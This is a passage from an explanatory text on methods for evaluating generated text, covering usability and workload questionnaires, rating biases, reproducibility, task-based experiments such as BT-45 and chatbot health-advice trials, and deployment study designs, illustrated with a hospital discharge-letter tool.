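The score of 72.5 is not a percentage of how usable the tool is or how much of the work the doctor completed. Brooke's later retrospective, also titled *SUS*, explains that the range of 0 to 100 was a marketing decision, because managers would understand it more easily than a range of 10 to 50. It gives 68 as the average score across many systems, so this doctor rated the tool slightly above average. The hospital would need ratings from more than one doctor, though research that Brooke cites found that 8 to 12 users can be enough for a reliable result.

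Evaluators also can't tell from the score what is wrong with a tool. Brooke warns that answers to single statements mean little on their own, so the 3 for inconsistency isn't necessarily a complaint. None of the ten statements is about the text that a tool writes. SUS scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks.

According to *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires, the original paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers tested the scale, and Brooke reports correlations of 0.79 and 0.95 with two longer usability questionnaires. Those questionnaires are also self-reports, so the correlations support SUS as a measure of how usable people think a system is. Brooke also reports that people gave a system much the same scores after seeing it for only five or six seconds as after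 extended use. A hospital should therefore check that respondents have worked with the tool, because the scores don't show whether they have.

### NASA-TLX

The hospital could use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) to measure how demanding doctors find the work. NASA developed it for work such as flying aircraft, but it is now used far beyond aviation. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it.

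Respondents rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They also see all 15 possible pairs of these aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose an aspect, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

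Suppose a doctor rates mental demand 70, physical demand 5, time pressure 60, effort 50, frustration 40 and performance 30, with weights of 5, 0, 3, 3, 1 and 3. The weighted ratings add up to 810, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a workload of 54. The plain average of the six ratings is 42.5, mainly because it counts physical demand, which hardly matters for writing letters, as much as mental demand.

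Many researchers skip the weights to save time, and MeasuringU, a usability research firm, reports mixed findings on whether this makes the scores more or less sensitive. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), a crowdsourced comparison of different versions, found that the full procedure offered more insight with a reasonable burden on participants. Because the two versions can give quite different scores, evaluators should state which one they used and not compare scores across versions.

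The "performance" rating is easy to misread, because it measures how successful people think they were. Its scale also runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so the doctor's 30 is a fairly favourable self-assessment. According to NASA's manual, this order has confused some people.

### When to ask

People can rate a system while they use it or afterwards, and the ratings may differ. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, had people look up answers to questions using four methods: web pages with links between related items, keyword search on the web, cross-referenced paper documents and indexed paper documents. Participants rated their confidence in the accuracy of their answers as they worked. At the end, they rated each method for speed, accuracy and usability.

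| | Linked web pages | Web search | Cross-referenced paper | Indexed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time (seconds) | 83.3 | 106.6 | 121.3 | 104.6 |
| Actual accuracy | 77.3% | 78.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Confidence, during use | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Speed rating, afterwards | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy rating, afterwards | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Usability rating, afterwards | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

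Participants were about as fast with indexed paper as with web search, but afterwards they rated indexed paper much lower for speed. They were slowest with cross-referenced paper and least confident while using it, but they later rated indexed paper lowest. These later ratings ranked the four methods just as the designer had predicted from intuition. If Raghavan and Perlman had collected only these ratings, they might have concluded that the designer was right.

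The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because participants answered different questions at the two points. Accuracy was the only topic covered both times, and actual accuracy hardly varied between methods, so there was little difference for either set of ratings to reflect. Within the task, though, participants were clearly more confident about correct answers.

Delay may harm ratings less if people can review what they did. NASA's manual reports that in two simulation studies, ratings people gave while watching a replay of their work correlated highly with those they had given at the time. The hospital could ask doctors how confident they are in each letter as they sign it, then give them the SUS after a week. Raghavan and Perlman suggest that later ratings, though poor evidence of performance, may better reflect the impression that determines whether people use a system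 again. Frequent questions interrupt the work, so the hospital should exclude the time spent answering them from its timings.

### Callers who thought they had succeeded

Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of NLG in an end-to-end Spoken dialogue system*, compared users' reports of their own success with an annotator's record of it. Their system recommended restaurants in San Francisco over the telephone. They tested two versions of the component that words the system's replies. TopBound had learned from examples labelled by hand, and Proposed had learned from examples labelled by a program, which is much cheaper. They hoped that Proposed would do as well as TopBound. In an earlier test away from the live system, raters had noticed no difference between the two in understanding, phrasing or naturalness.

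The researchers recruited 72 people through a crowdsourcing site and paid them $2 for every four calls. Each call had a scenario, such as finding an Indian restaurant in the centre, or an African one if there was none, and asking for its address and whether it was good for lunch. After each call, participants said whether they had succeeded (yes or no) and answered four further questions on a six-point scale. Separately, an annotator counted a call as successful only if the caller was told about a restaurant that matched the request and got correct answers to any other questions they asked.

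| | TopBound (365 calls) | Proposed (299 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived success | 94.79% | 89.63% |
| Annotated success | 60.82% | 61.20% |
| Finding the information (1–6) | 4.70 | 4.60 |
| Understanding (1–6) | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Presentation of information (1–6) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Repetitiveness (1–6) | 4.36 | 4.22 |

Callers rated TopBound significantly higher for perceived success and for presentation of information. The other ratings did not differ significantly, and neither did annotated success. The percentages imply that in at least 209 of the 664 calls, nearly a third, the caller reported success but the annotator counted a failure.

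Hastie and colleagues believe that callers overestimated their success by answering "yes" if they had received information on any restaurant. This would explain why perceived success was so far above annotated success for both versions, but not why it was higher for TopBound. The wording is a more likely cause of that difference. About 4% of Proposed's sentences were odd, such as one describing a restaurant as "a perfect place for children out", and the researchers think these may have lowered its ratings. Since the two versions differed only in their wording, callers may have based their answers about success partly on how well the system spoke.

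The ratings were therefore useful for detecting a difference in wording, but badly misleading about how often callers got what they asked for. The comparison of annotated success is also limited, because one person annotated all the calls and nobody can check whether a second annotator would have agreed. Even if the annotations are right, a rough calculation that treats the calls as independent gives a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points on the difference between the versions. The study could therefore have missed a real five-point advantage for TopBound, which is what callers perceived. Each participant made about nine calls on average, so the calls were not fully independent and the true margin is probably wider.

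### Vague questions, halo effects and politeness

Ratings can be misleading even when everyone answers in good faith, often because the criterion is vague. If the hospital asks whether a letter is "good", one doctor may think of the grammar and another of the missing follow-up appointment. Van Miltenburg and Lin note widespread confusion over the names researchers give to qualities of a text. Mei and colleagues found that 98% of papers named the qualities people rated, but only about half included guidelines on how to judge them.

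Vague criteria usually show up as disagreement between raters. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer, but some answers will match by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Mei and colleagues tested their own coders on yes-or-no questions about papers, the coders agreed 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51. A low kappa can result from a vague question, or from differences of opinion among raters who understood the question in the same way. Asking a few raters to explain their answers will often reveal the cause.

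A halo effect occurs when a person's general impression of something influences their ratings of its particular qualities. The typical sign is that ratings of different qualities rise and fall together while measurements of those qualities do not. In Raghavan and Perlman's experiment, the later accuracy ratings ranged from 6.8 to 8.8 and followed the usability ratings, although actual accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 78.1%. The hospital could also test for a halo with practice letters that contain planted errors. If doctors check a well-written practice letter against the record and still rate its accuracy highly, their ratings are poor evidence of accuracy.

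People tend to give higher ratings across the board out of politeness to the experimenter. If doctors praise the tool to its developer but complain to colleagues or stop using it, politeness is a likely explanation. In the restaurant study, the most common answer to every six-point question was 6 for both versions, even though the annotator judged that about 39% of calls had failed. Politeness may have contributed, though the callers may also have been easy to please. The hospital can reduce the problem by having someone other than the developer collect anonymous answers. Politeness distorts comparisons less than single scores, as long as the doctors don't know which version the experimenter prefers.

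### Ceiling effects with fluent text

A rating scale cannot show which texts are better if most of them get nearly full marks. Yao and colleagues (2022) had people rate the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The human-written ones averaged 4.95, and those from their new system averaged 4.71. A system that wrote more readable ones than people did could have scored at most 0.05 higher.

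In a ceiling effect, answers cluster at the top of the scale. Adding more points to the scale may not help, since raters who see nothing wrong will still choose the highest. It is usually better to ask raters to choose between two texts, or to ask about a quality on which the texts still differ, such as whether they omit anything important.

### Raters who use chatbots

Paid raters may give the job to a language model. For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they evidently had not typed, which was consistent with help from AI or another person. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on the tasks and answered questionnaires less consistently. In simulations, undetected cheating at this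 rate shrank the measured effects by 10% and raised the number of participants a study needed by up to 30%.

Other evidence suggests that fully automated answers are rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a person had probably not written. Among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, about 16% did, though the researchers think these came mostly from older, cruder bots. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test. The results do not contradict those of Asher and colleagues, because a person pasting in a chatbot's answer is different from a program completing the whole survey.

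Asking participants gives a rough idea of how many use language models to answer questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey in which about two-thirds of Prolific users said they had never used one to answer open-ended questions. The researchers promised that admitting to it would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, but some people may still have been reluctant to do so.

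An evaluator can't learn anything from the keystrokes of someone who only ticks boxes, so a rating task should include at least one question that requires a typed answer. One person may also pose as several raters. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) examined two Mechanical Turk studies and found that between 33% and 56.4% of accounts probably belonged to people with several accounts. If one person answers as five raters, the five sets of ratings will agree well, and the evaluator may mistake this agreement for reliability. The hospital avoids most of these problems by asking its own doctors.

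### Results that do not repeat

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) treats as a basic requirement that repeating an evaluation should lead to the same conclusions. Researchers had rarely checked this for human evaluations. Several laboratories have since repeated published human evaluations, using the original materials where possible. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats and compares them with those from the two previous years.

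Their main measure is a coefficient of variation, the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of the average score, corrected for the small number of studies. They call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. When new raters repeated Yao and colleagues' readability ratings, the system's score fell from 4.71 to 3.85. The average coefficient was about 26, so the exact scores were unreliable, but the three sources of text came out in the same order.

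In other cases, the ranking changed as well. August and colleagues (2022) had two people check definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. Both found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system with the fewest errors in the original study had the most in the repeat. Reif and colleagues (2022) had raters score from 0 to 100 how well rewritten sentences kept the original meaning, and the method that ranked first in the original study ranked last in the repeat. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of fluency either. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one system's text than the original participants had been.

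Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, point out that identical experiments can give different results because they sample different texts or raters, or because somebody ran one of them badly. It is often hard to tell which. Belz and colleagues replaced the raters with language models for three sets of studies with conflicting results, including those of August and Reif. The models' ratings supported August and colleagues' original result but were inconclusive for Reif and colleagues'. Belz and colleagues caution that a repeat whose results differ from the models' ratings is not necessarily faulty, since its raters may have been unusual.

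Across the 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, results tended to repeat better with more raters and with fewer possible answers. Seven of the eight sets with a coefficient below 11 gave raters at most three options. Results also repeated somewhat better when raters chose between texts (average coefficient 16) than when they scored texts one at a time (23). The collection is small and varied, so these patterns do not prove that changing the format would make a given study more reliable.

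The two worst results, with coefficients of 85 and 150, came from asking people to count facts that contradicted the data and to count redundancies. These results complicate Reiter's advice to have people mark specific errors. The coefficients may be high partly because, when the average count is close to zero, a small difference between two studies is a large percentage of it. Counting facts that the data supported, which are usually more numerous, gave a coefficient of only 12. Still, the hospital should not rely on one doctor's count of errors. It could have a second group of doctors mark the same letters under the same instructions, then check whether they find the same errors and prefer the same version of the tool.

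## Testing whether the text helps people do a task

Even reliable ratings would not show whether the discharge-letter tool helps doctors finish a correct letter sooner. To find out, the hospital could have doctors write letters for invented patients, some with the tool and some without, then compare how long they took and how many errors they left in.

### Designing the experiment

The task needs a right answer that other experts would accept. For each invented patient, two consultants and a pharmacist could list what the letter must contain, such as every medicine with its dose and every follow-up appointment. A letter is correct if it includes everything on the list and contradicts nothing in the patient's record. The experts should finish their lists before the experiment starts and drop any patient they cannot agree on. The people checking the letters should not know which ones the doctors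 wrote with the tool.

The baseline should be what doctors would otherwise use. If they already use a template program, showing that the new tool beats typing from scratch would not justify replacing that program. The hospital could test all three methods.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. Medical students would be easier to recruit than busy doctors, but they have less practice at writing letters. They might gain more from a draft than doctors would, or be worse at noticing what is wrong with it.

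The hospital must also decide who uses which method. It could assign each doctor to one method at random, so that nobody can steer the quickest writers into one group. With only a few dozen doctors, though, one group may still be quicker by chance. Having every doctor use all three methods avoids this, but doctors would remember a patient's letter if they had already written it once. Each doctor therefore needs different patients for each method, and some patients' letters are harder to write than others.

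A Latin square deals with both problems by rotating the methods. The hospital splits the patients into three sets and randomly divides the doctors into three groups:

| | Patients 1–8 | Patients 9–16 | Patients 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | New tool | Template | From scratch |
| **Group 2** | Template | From scratch | New tool |
| **Group 3** | From scratch | New tool | Template |

Each method appears once in every row and once in every column, so a slow group or a hard set of patients affects all three methods alike. If the doctors work from left to right, each method also comes first, second and third once, which evens out the effects of practice and tiredness. However, the template comes straight after the new tool in two groups and never straight after writing from scratch. This could distort the results if doctors carry habits over from one method to the next. The hospital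 could add three groups that use the methods in the reverse order.

People can trade speed for accuracy, so the hospital has to record both for every letter, as researchers do in experiments on referring expressions. The time should be measured from when the doctor opens the record until they sign the letter, to include checking the draft. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Reporting only the scores or only the times would have been misleading.

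### How many people to test

Suppose 60% of letters are correct with the template program, and the hospital wants to be able to detect an improvement to 70%. If each doctor writes one letter, the number of doctors it needs for each method is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

n = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference in 5% of experiments if the methods were equally good. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference between the two percentages has the largest effect on the number of doctors needed, because the formula squares it. To detect an improvement from 60% to 65%, the hospital would need about 1,467 doctors for each method.

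A trial needs far fewer people to detect a large effect. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. By the same formula, 16 students per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

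Few hospitals have 706 doctors to spare, but each doctor can write several letters. Ten letters by one doctor provide less information than ten letters by ten doctors, because a careful doctor tends to get most of them right. If the correlation between letters by the same doctor is 0.1, the number of letters needed for each method is:

letters = 353 × [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 671

With ten letters per doctor, the experiment needs 68 doctors per method, or 136 in total. An evaluator who treated the letters as independent would recruit only 36 per method, which is too few.

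The hospital needs even fewer doctors if each one uses both methods, because it can then compare letters written by the same doctor with each method. With ten letters per method and the same correlation, it would need about 32 doctors in total. This figure is based on the assumption that the tool helps every doctor by about the same amount, and it doesn't account for differences between patients. If all the doctors write about the same 20 invented patients, the result may depend on which patients the hospital invented, however many doctors take part.

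### Text and graphs in intensive care

Researchers ran experiments like this long before language models. Monitors in neonatal intensive care show a baby's heart rate, oxygen levels, blood pressure and temperature as line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether staff would make better decisions if they read a description instead. Two experts wrote texts that described about 40 minutes of data without interpreting the data. Forty doctors and nurses, eight from each of five levels of seniority, saw half of the scenarios as graphs and half as text. For each scenario, they chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18.

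Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they viewed graphs, and they were equally fast with both. Seniority made no significant difference. Yet most participants said they preferred the graphs, so a unit that had only asked its staff which format they wanted would have kept the one that led to worse decisions.

The expert texts took too much skilled work to be practical on a ward, so the next experiment, whose answer key was described earlier, added texts generated by BT-45. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, report that the 35 participants included every junior and senior doctor in the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. The researchers divided the 24 scenarios into three sets of eight and rotated the sets across graphs, human texts and generated texts. Each participant came to three sessions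 within ten days and saw one format in each. Nobody told them that a computer had written some of the texts.

| | Graphs | Human text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average decision score (−1 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Seconds to the first action, if appropriate | 73 | 77 | 79 |

Staff made significantly better decisions with human texts than with graphs or generated texts. Scores for graphs and generated texts did not differ significantly, and times did not differ significantly between any of the formats. Human texts also scored higher than the other two in a further analysis, which tested whether the differences held across the 24 scenarios instead of across the staff.

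Van der Meulen and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the generated texts supported decisions at least as well as the familiar graphs. The experiment could only just detect the 0.06 advantage of human-written texts over graphs, so it could easily have missed a 0.03 disadvantage for generated texts. However, the staff used graphs every day and had little practice with the texts, which makes the similar performance of generated texts and graphs more impressive.

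They also suggest that generated text could help inexperienced staff in particular, but the scores give this little support. Junior doctors did better with generated texts than with graphs (0.35 against 0.29), but junior nurses did slightly worse (0.28 against 0.31). Each group had only eight or nine people, and the differences between groups were not significant.

The answer key is a more serious weakness. The three clinicians who wrote the human texts also decided which actions were appropriate. They tried to keep clinical interpretation out of the texts, and a computer scientist checked for it, but they still had to choose which changes in the data to mention. If they chose the changes they would act on, readers of their texts had a better chance of matching their key. Having different experts write the texts and the key would have removed this doubt. This problem does not affect the comparison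 between graphs and generated texts.

Their way of measuring time also has drawbacks. They timed only the trials in which the first action was appropriate, so that hasty wrong answers would not make a format look fast. This precaution is sensible, but the remaining trials may be easier for one format than for another. They also measured only the time to the first action, although staff could go on to choose several more. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by reporting the full time for all trials alongside the error rate.

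### Tracing decisions back to the text

BT-45's developers could tell from the scores that human texts were better, but not what to change. Gatt and Portet tried to find out by comparing the two texts for each scenario. They marked every clinical event in the 48 texts, such as a fall in oxygen or a change to the ventilator, and counted events and words. They also estimated each event's relevance, counting it as relevant if it concerned the same bodily function as one of the appropriate actions. For example, a fall in oxygen was relevant to adjusting the ventilator because both concern breathing.

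Staff tended to score lower when BT-45's texts mentioned more events (a correlation of −0.47), although the researchers had expected more information, especially relevant information, to improve their decisions. The same tendency in the human-written texts was weaker and not significant. Long texts may have distracted readers, but the babies who were hardest to treat may also have had more events to report, in which case the length of the texts did not cause the lower scores.

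Gatt and Portet then compared the two texts for each scenario. Where the texts differed more in the number of events, the decision scores also differed more, though this accounted for only about 20% of the variation. Relevance accounted for less than 2%. They conclude that the link between content and decisions was weak at best.

Their measures may have missed important differences between the texts. "Oxygen falls to 60%" and "oxygen stays stable" counted as the same kind of event, although only the first calls for action. The counts also didn't reflect how well a text connected events into a story, which BT-45 often failed to do. BT-45 also seldom mentioned faulty sensor readings, whereas the human writers sometimes did, which alerted staff that a sensor needed attention. A developer would learn more from a task experiment by testing one of these differences at a time, for example by giving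 some readers BT-45's text with mentions of sensor faults added.

### Summaries that save time

A text can help with one task and hinder another. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2024) had 20 university students do three kinds of task using either a full news article or a summary of it. The summaries came from people and from eight systems, including GPT-3, an early large language model. For question answering, the students answered four questions about each article. For classification, they chose topic labels from a list of 11. For similarity, they rated on a scale from 1 to 4 how similar two articles were, and the researchers compared these ratings with existing ones.

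The researchers used a ten-by-ten Latin square for each set of ten students. Each student saw every article in only one version, with ten articles in each of the ten versions. A website recorded their answers and times, and blocked copying and searching.

The researchers wrote two sets of questions for the question-answering task, one from the full articles and the other from the human summaries.

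| Task | Result with | Full article | Human summary | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written from the article | Exact answers | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| | Seconds | 212 | 83 | 88 |
| Questions written from the human summary | Exact answers | 32% | 54% | 22% |
| | Seconds | 280 | 94 | 106 |
| Classification | Exact labels | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| | Seconds | 73 | 34 | 30 |
| Similarity | Error (lower is better) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
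| | Seconds | 38 | 20 | 22 |

Summaries saved time in every task. Students classified articles as well from a summary as from the full text, in less than half the time. But when they had to answer questions about details in the article, they got fewer than half as many right from a summary as from the full text, because a short summary has to leave most details out. Saying that "summaries save readers 60% of their time" would therefore mislead anyone who needs those details.

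Combining time and accuracy into one number would not help either. On the questions written from the articles, students gave about 0.57 correct answers a minute with the full text and 0.65 with summaries. The summaries score higher only because students using them finished so quickly, even though most of their answers were wrong or missing.

Pu and colleagues also say that participants performed better with summaries in the similarity task, but averaged over all the summaries, the error was 11% higher than with the full articles. Participants did perform better with the human summaries and with those from three systems. Two of the worst results came from T5, an older language model, and from a program that copied the article's opening sentences.

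The human summaries did poorly on one set of questions but very well on the other, where they beat the full article. The researchers had written that second set from the same summaries, which guaranteed that the summaries contained the answers. The hospital could make the same mistake by listing what a letter must contain after reading the tool's drafts.

### Chatbots with and without people

The health-query study that Reiter uses to argue for testing with real people is also a good example of a task experiment with language models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people work out what might be wrong with them and what to do about it. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were leading models when they collected their data between August and October 2024.

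Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised each one until they all agreed which of five courses of action was right, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Some of the answers therefore came from people who had not written the scenarios, whereas in the BT-45 experiment the same people set both the cases and the answers.

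The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of the three models or to a control group, matching the make-up of each group to the national population. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. Those assigned to a model could send it as many messages as they liked.

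The researchers also ran two tests without human participants. They gave the models the full scenarios and asked for the answers directly. They then replaced the participants with simulated users by instructing GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult one of the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
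| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Real people without a model | over 40% | about the same as with a model |

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* is the source of the figure for how often people named a condition without a model. People in the control group were significantly more likely to name a relevant condition than people using any of the three models. The groups did not differ significantly in what they chose to do.

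The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances of a match. The course of action allows a fairer comparison, since both people and models had to choose one of five options. That gap was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not significant.

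Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the conversations went wrong. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, a much lower rate than when they were given the full scenario. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

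Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The simulated users had less trouble of this kind, and their choices varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulated results only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would struggle to choose a course of action, and did not predict which conditions they would miss. A developer could not have used these simulations to decide which problems to fix first. Other instructions might produce more realistic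 simulated patients, but someone would have to compare those with real people before relying on them.

### Newer models

All three models are now old. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, replied that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. That is very likely true, but the tested models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Whether newer models help people more depends on how well they ask for missing symptoms and get people to act on good advice.

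Later trials have involved people with medical training, who can describe a case better than most patients can. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested physicians with GPT-5.4, a much newer model. The physicians did modestly better with its help, but still worse than the leading models did alone. The transcripts contained many good recommendations from the assistant that the physicians left out of their answers, much as participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did not use good advice they were given. If the physicians had included every recommendation, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and the assistant's.

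Other results are more favourable. The medical students in the rheumatology trial more than doubled their share of correct diagnoses. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

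That last study also examined what physicians did when they and the model disagreed. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to accept its correct advice (77%, against 34% without such a source). But physicians who had been right were less likely to resist its incorrect advice (35%, against 92%). So whether citations help overall depends on how often the model is wrong. An experiment that used only cases the model got right would have shown only the benefit. The hospital should therefore include drafts with errors, at about the rate the tool makes them, and report the results for good and bad drafts separately.

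None of these later trials tested members of the public, so the question that Bean and colleagues asked remains open for newer models.

### Artificial tasks

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will suffer if they choose wrongly. Bean and colleagues' participants had no symptoms of their own and had to pick out the important details from a written scenario. Real patients may do better, since they can answer a chatbot's questions about how they feel and have more reason to keep asking. They may also do worse, because they are frightened or in pain. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also asks whether people have as much trouble giving the necessary context about their own concerns as they do about simulated ones.

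Researchers can collect real conversations, which may contain difficulties that invented cases leave out. *SymptomAI* (2026) assembled 13,917 conversations in which ordinary people described their symptoms, and criticised the usual tests for relying on synthetic examples, single questions or unusually difficult cases. Invented cases have agreed answers, but with real conversations somebody has to establish what was wrong with each person, and may never find out for those who recovered at home.

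The quiet setting would probably be the most artificial part of the hospital's test. Van der Meulen and colleagues tested hospital staff in a room near the ward while others covered their duties, and acknowledged to the staff that they could not examine the babies. A doctor who checks every line of a draft in such a room may skim it at the end of a night shift. The hospital could add interruptions or a realistic queue of letters, but only a trial in normal operation would show how carefully busy doctors check drafts.

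### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Ceiling effects can spoil task experiments as well as ratings. In Pu and colleagues' classification task, students chose exactly the right labels 88% to 91% of the time with nearly every version of the text, including summaries that did badly on the other tasks. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the summaries were equally good for classifying articles or the task was too easy to separate them. Students were still clearly faster with the summaries than with the full article.

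Very hard cases have the opposite effect and make the average benefit look very large. In one case from the rheumatology trial, none of the students without a language model found the right diagnosis, while 85.3% of those with one did. A trial with more routine cases would probably have found a smaller average benefit. The hospital could first test its invented patients on a few doctors, and replace any whose letters all the doctors get right or all get wrong. It should still keep the mix close to that of its real patients if it wants to estimate how much the tool would help in practice.

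### Missing baselines

By including a control group, Bean and colleagues showed that, for these models and scenarios, people did no better with a chatbot than with the sources they already use. Without that group, they could have reported only that people did worse with the models than the models did alone, and readers might have assumed that using a chatbot was still better than not using one.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret on its own. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of studies on how well people judge what care they need, found accuracies of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 76% for language models working alone. A chatbot whose users are right 60% of the time could therefore be helping them, harming them or making no difference.

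People without a chatbot can still search the internet. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 US adults to assess a medical case before and after an internet search. Searching made them slightly better at diagnosis but no better at judging how urgently the case needed care. A chatbot that helps people diagnose better than they do unaided might therefore help no more than a search engine does.

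Before-and-after comparisons, including the study of 46 physicians, also give people more time to think when they see a question again, and some would correct themselves without any help. The researchers could have separated the effect of the model from that of a second look by giving another group the same extra time with only their usual references. The hospital would need the same kind of control group to compare letters before and after doctors saw the tool's draft.

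## Measuring the effect of a deployed system

To learn how the discharge-letter tool affects ordinary work, the hospital has to deploy it and measure what changes. It also has to estimate what would have happened without the tool, because writing times can change for other reasons, such as a new form or a quiet month.

Reiter describes four designs for this kind of evaluation. The hospital could apply them as follows:

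| Design | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Draw lots to decide which doctors get the tool, then compare their letters with other doctors' letters from the same months |
| A/B test | Have its software choose at random which of two versions drafts each letter, then compare the logs |
| Before-and-after study | Give every doctor the tool, then compare this year's letters with last year's |
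| Observational study | Let doctors use the tool as they like and record what happens, with or without a comparison with non-users |

A randomised trial or an A/B test assigns people to groups at random, so apart from the tool, the groups differ only by chance, which statistical tests can allow for. Before-and-after and observational studies are easier to organise, but the letters they compare may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

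### A randomised trial of letters to smokers

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the trial of STOP, the system that wrote personalised letters encouraging people to quit smoking. The researchers contacted smokers through six general practices in Aberdeen, and randomly split the 2,553 who filled in a questionnaire about their smoking into three groups. One group received letters that STOP had written from their answers. Another received a fixed letter, based on what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a note thanking them for taking part. The fixed letter allowed the researchers to separate the effect of personalising a letter from the effect of sending one at all.

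Six months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had smoked in the past seven days and tried to test the saliva of everyone who said no. They counted anyone they could not reach or verify as a smoker.

| | STOP letter | Fixed letter | Thank-you note only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Verified as having quit | 30 (3.5%) | 37 (4.4%) | 22 (2.6%) |

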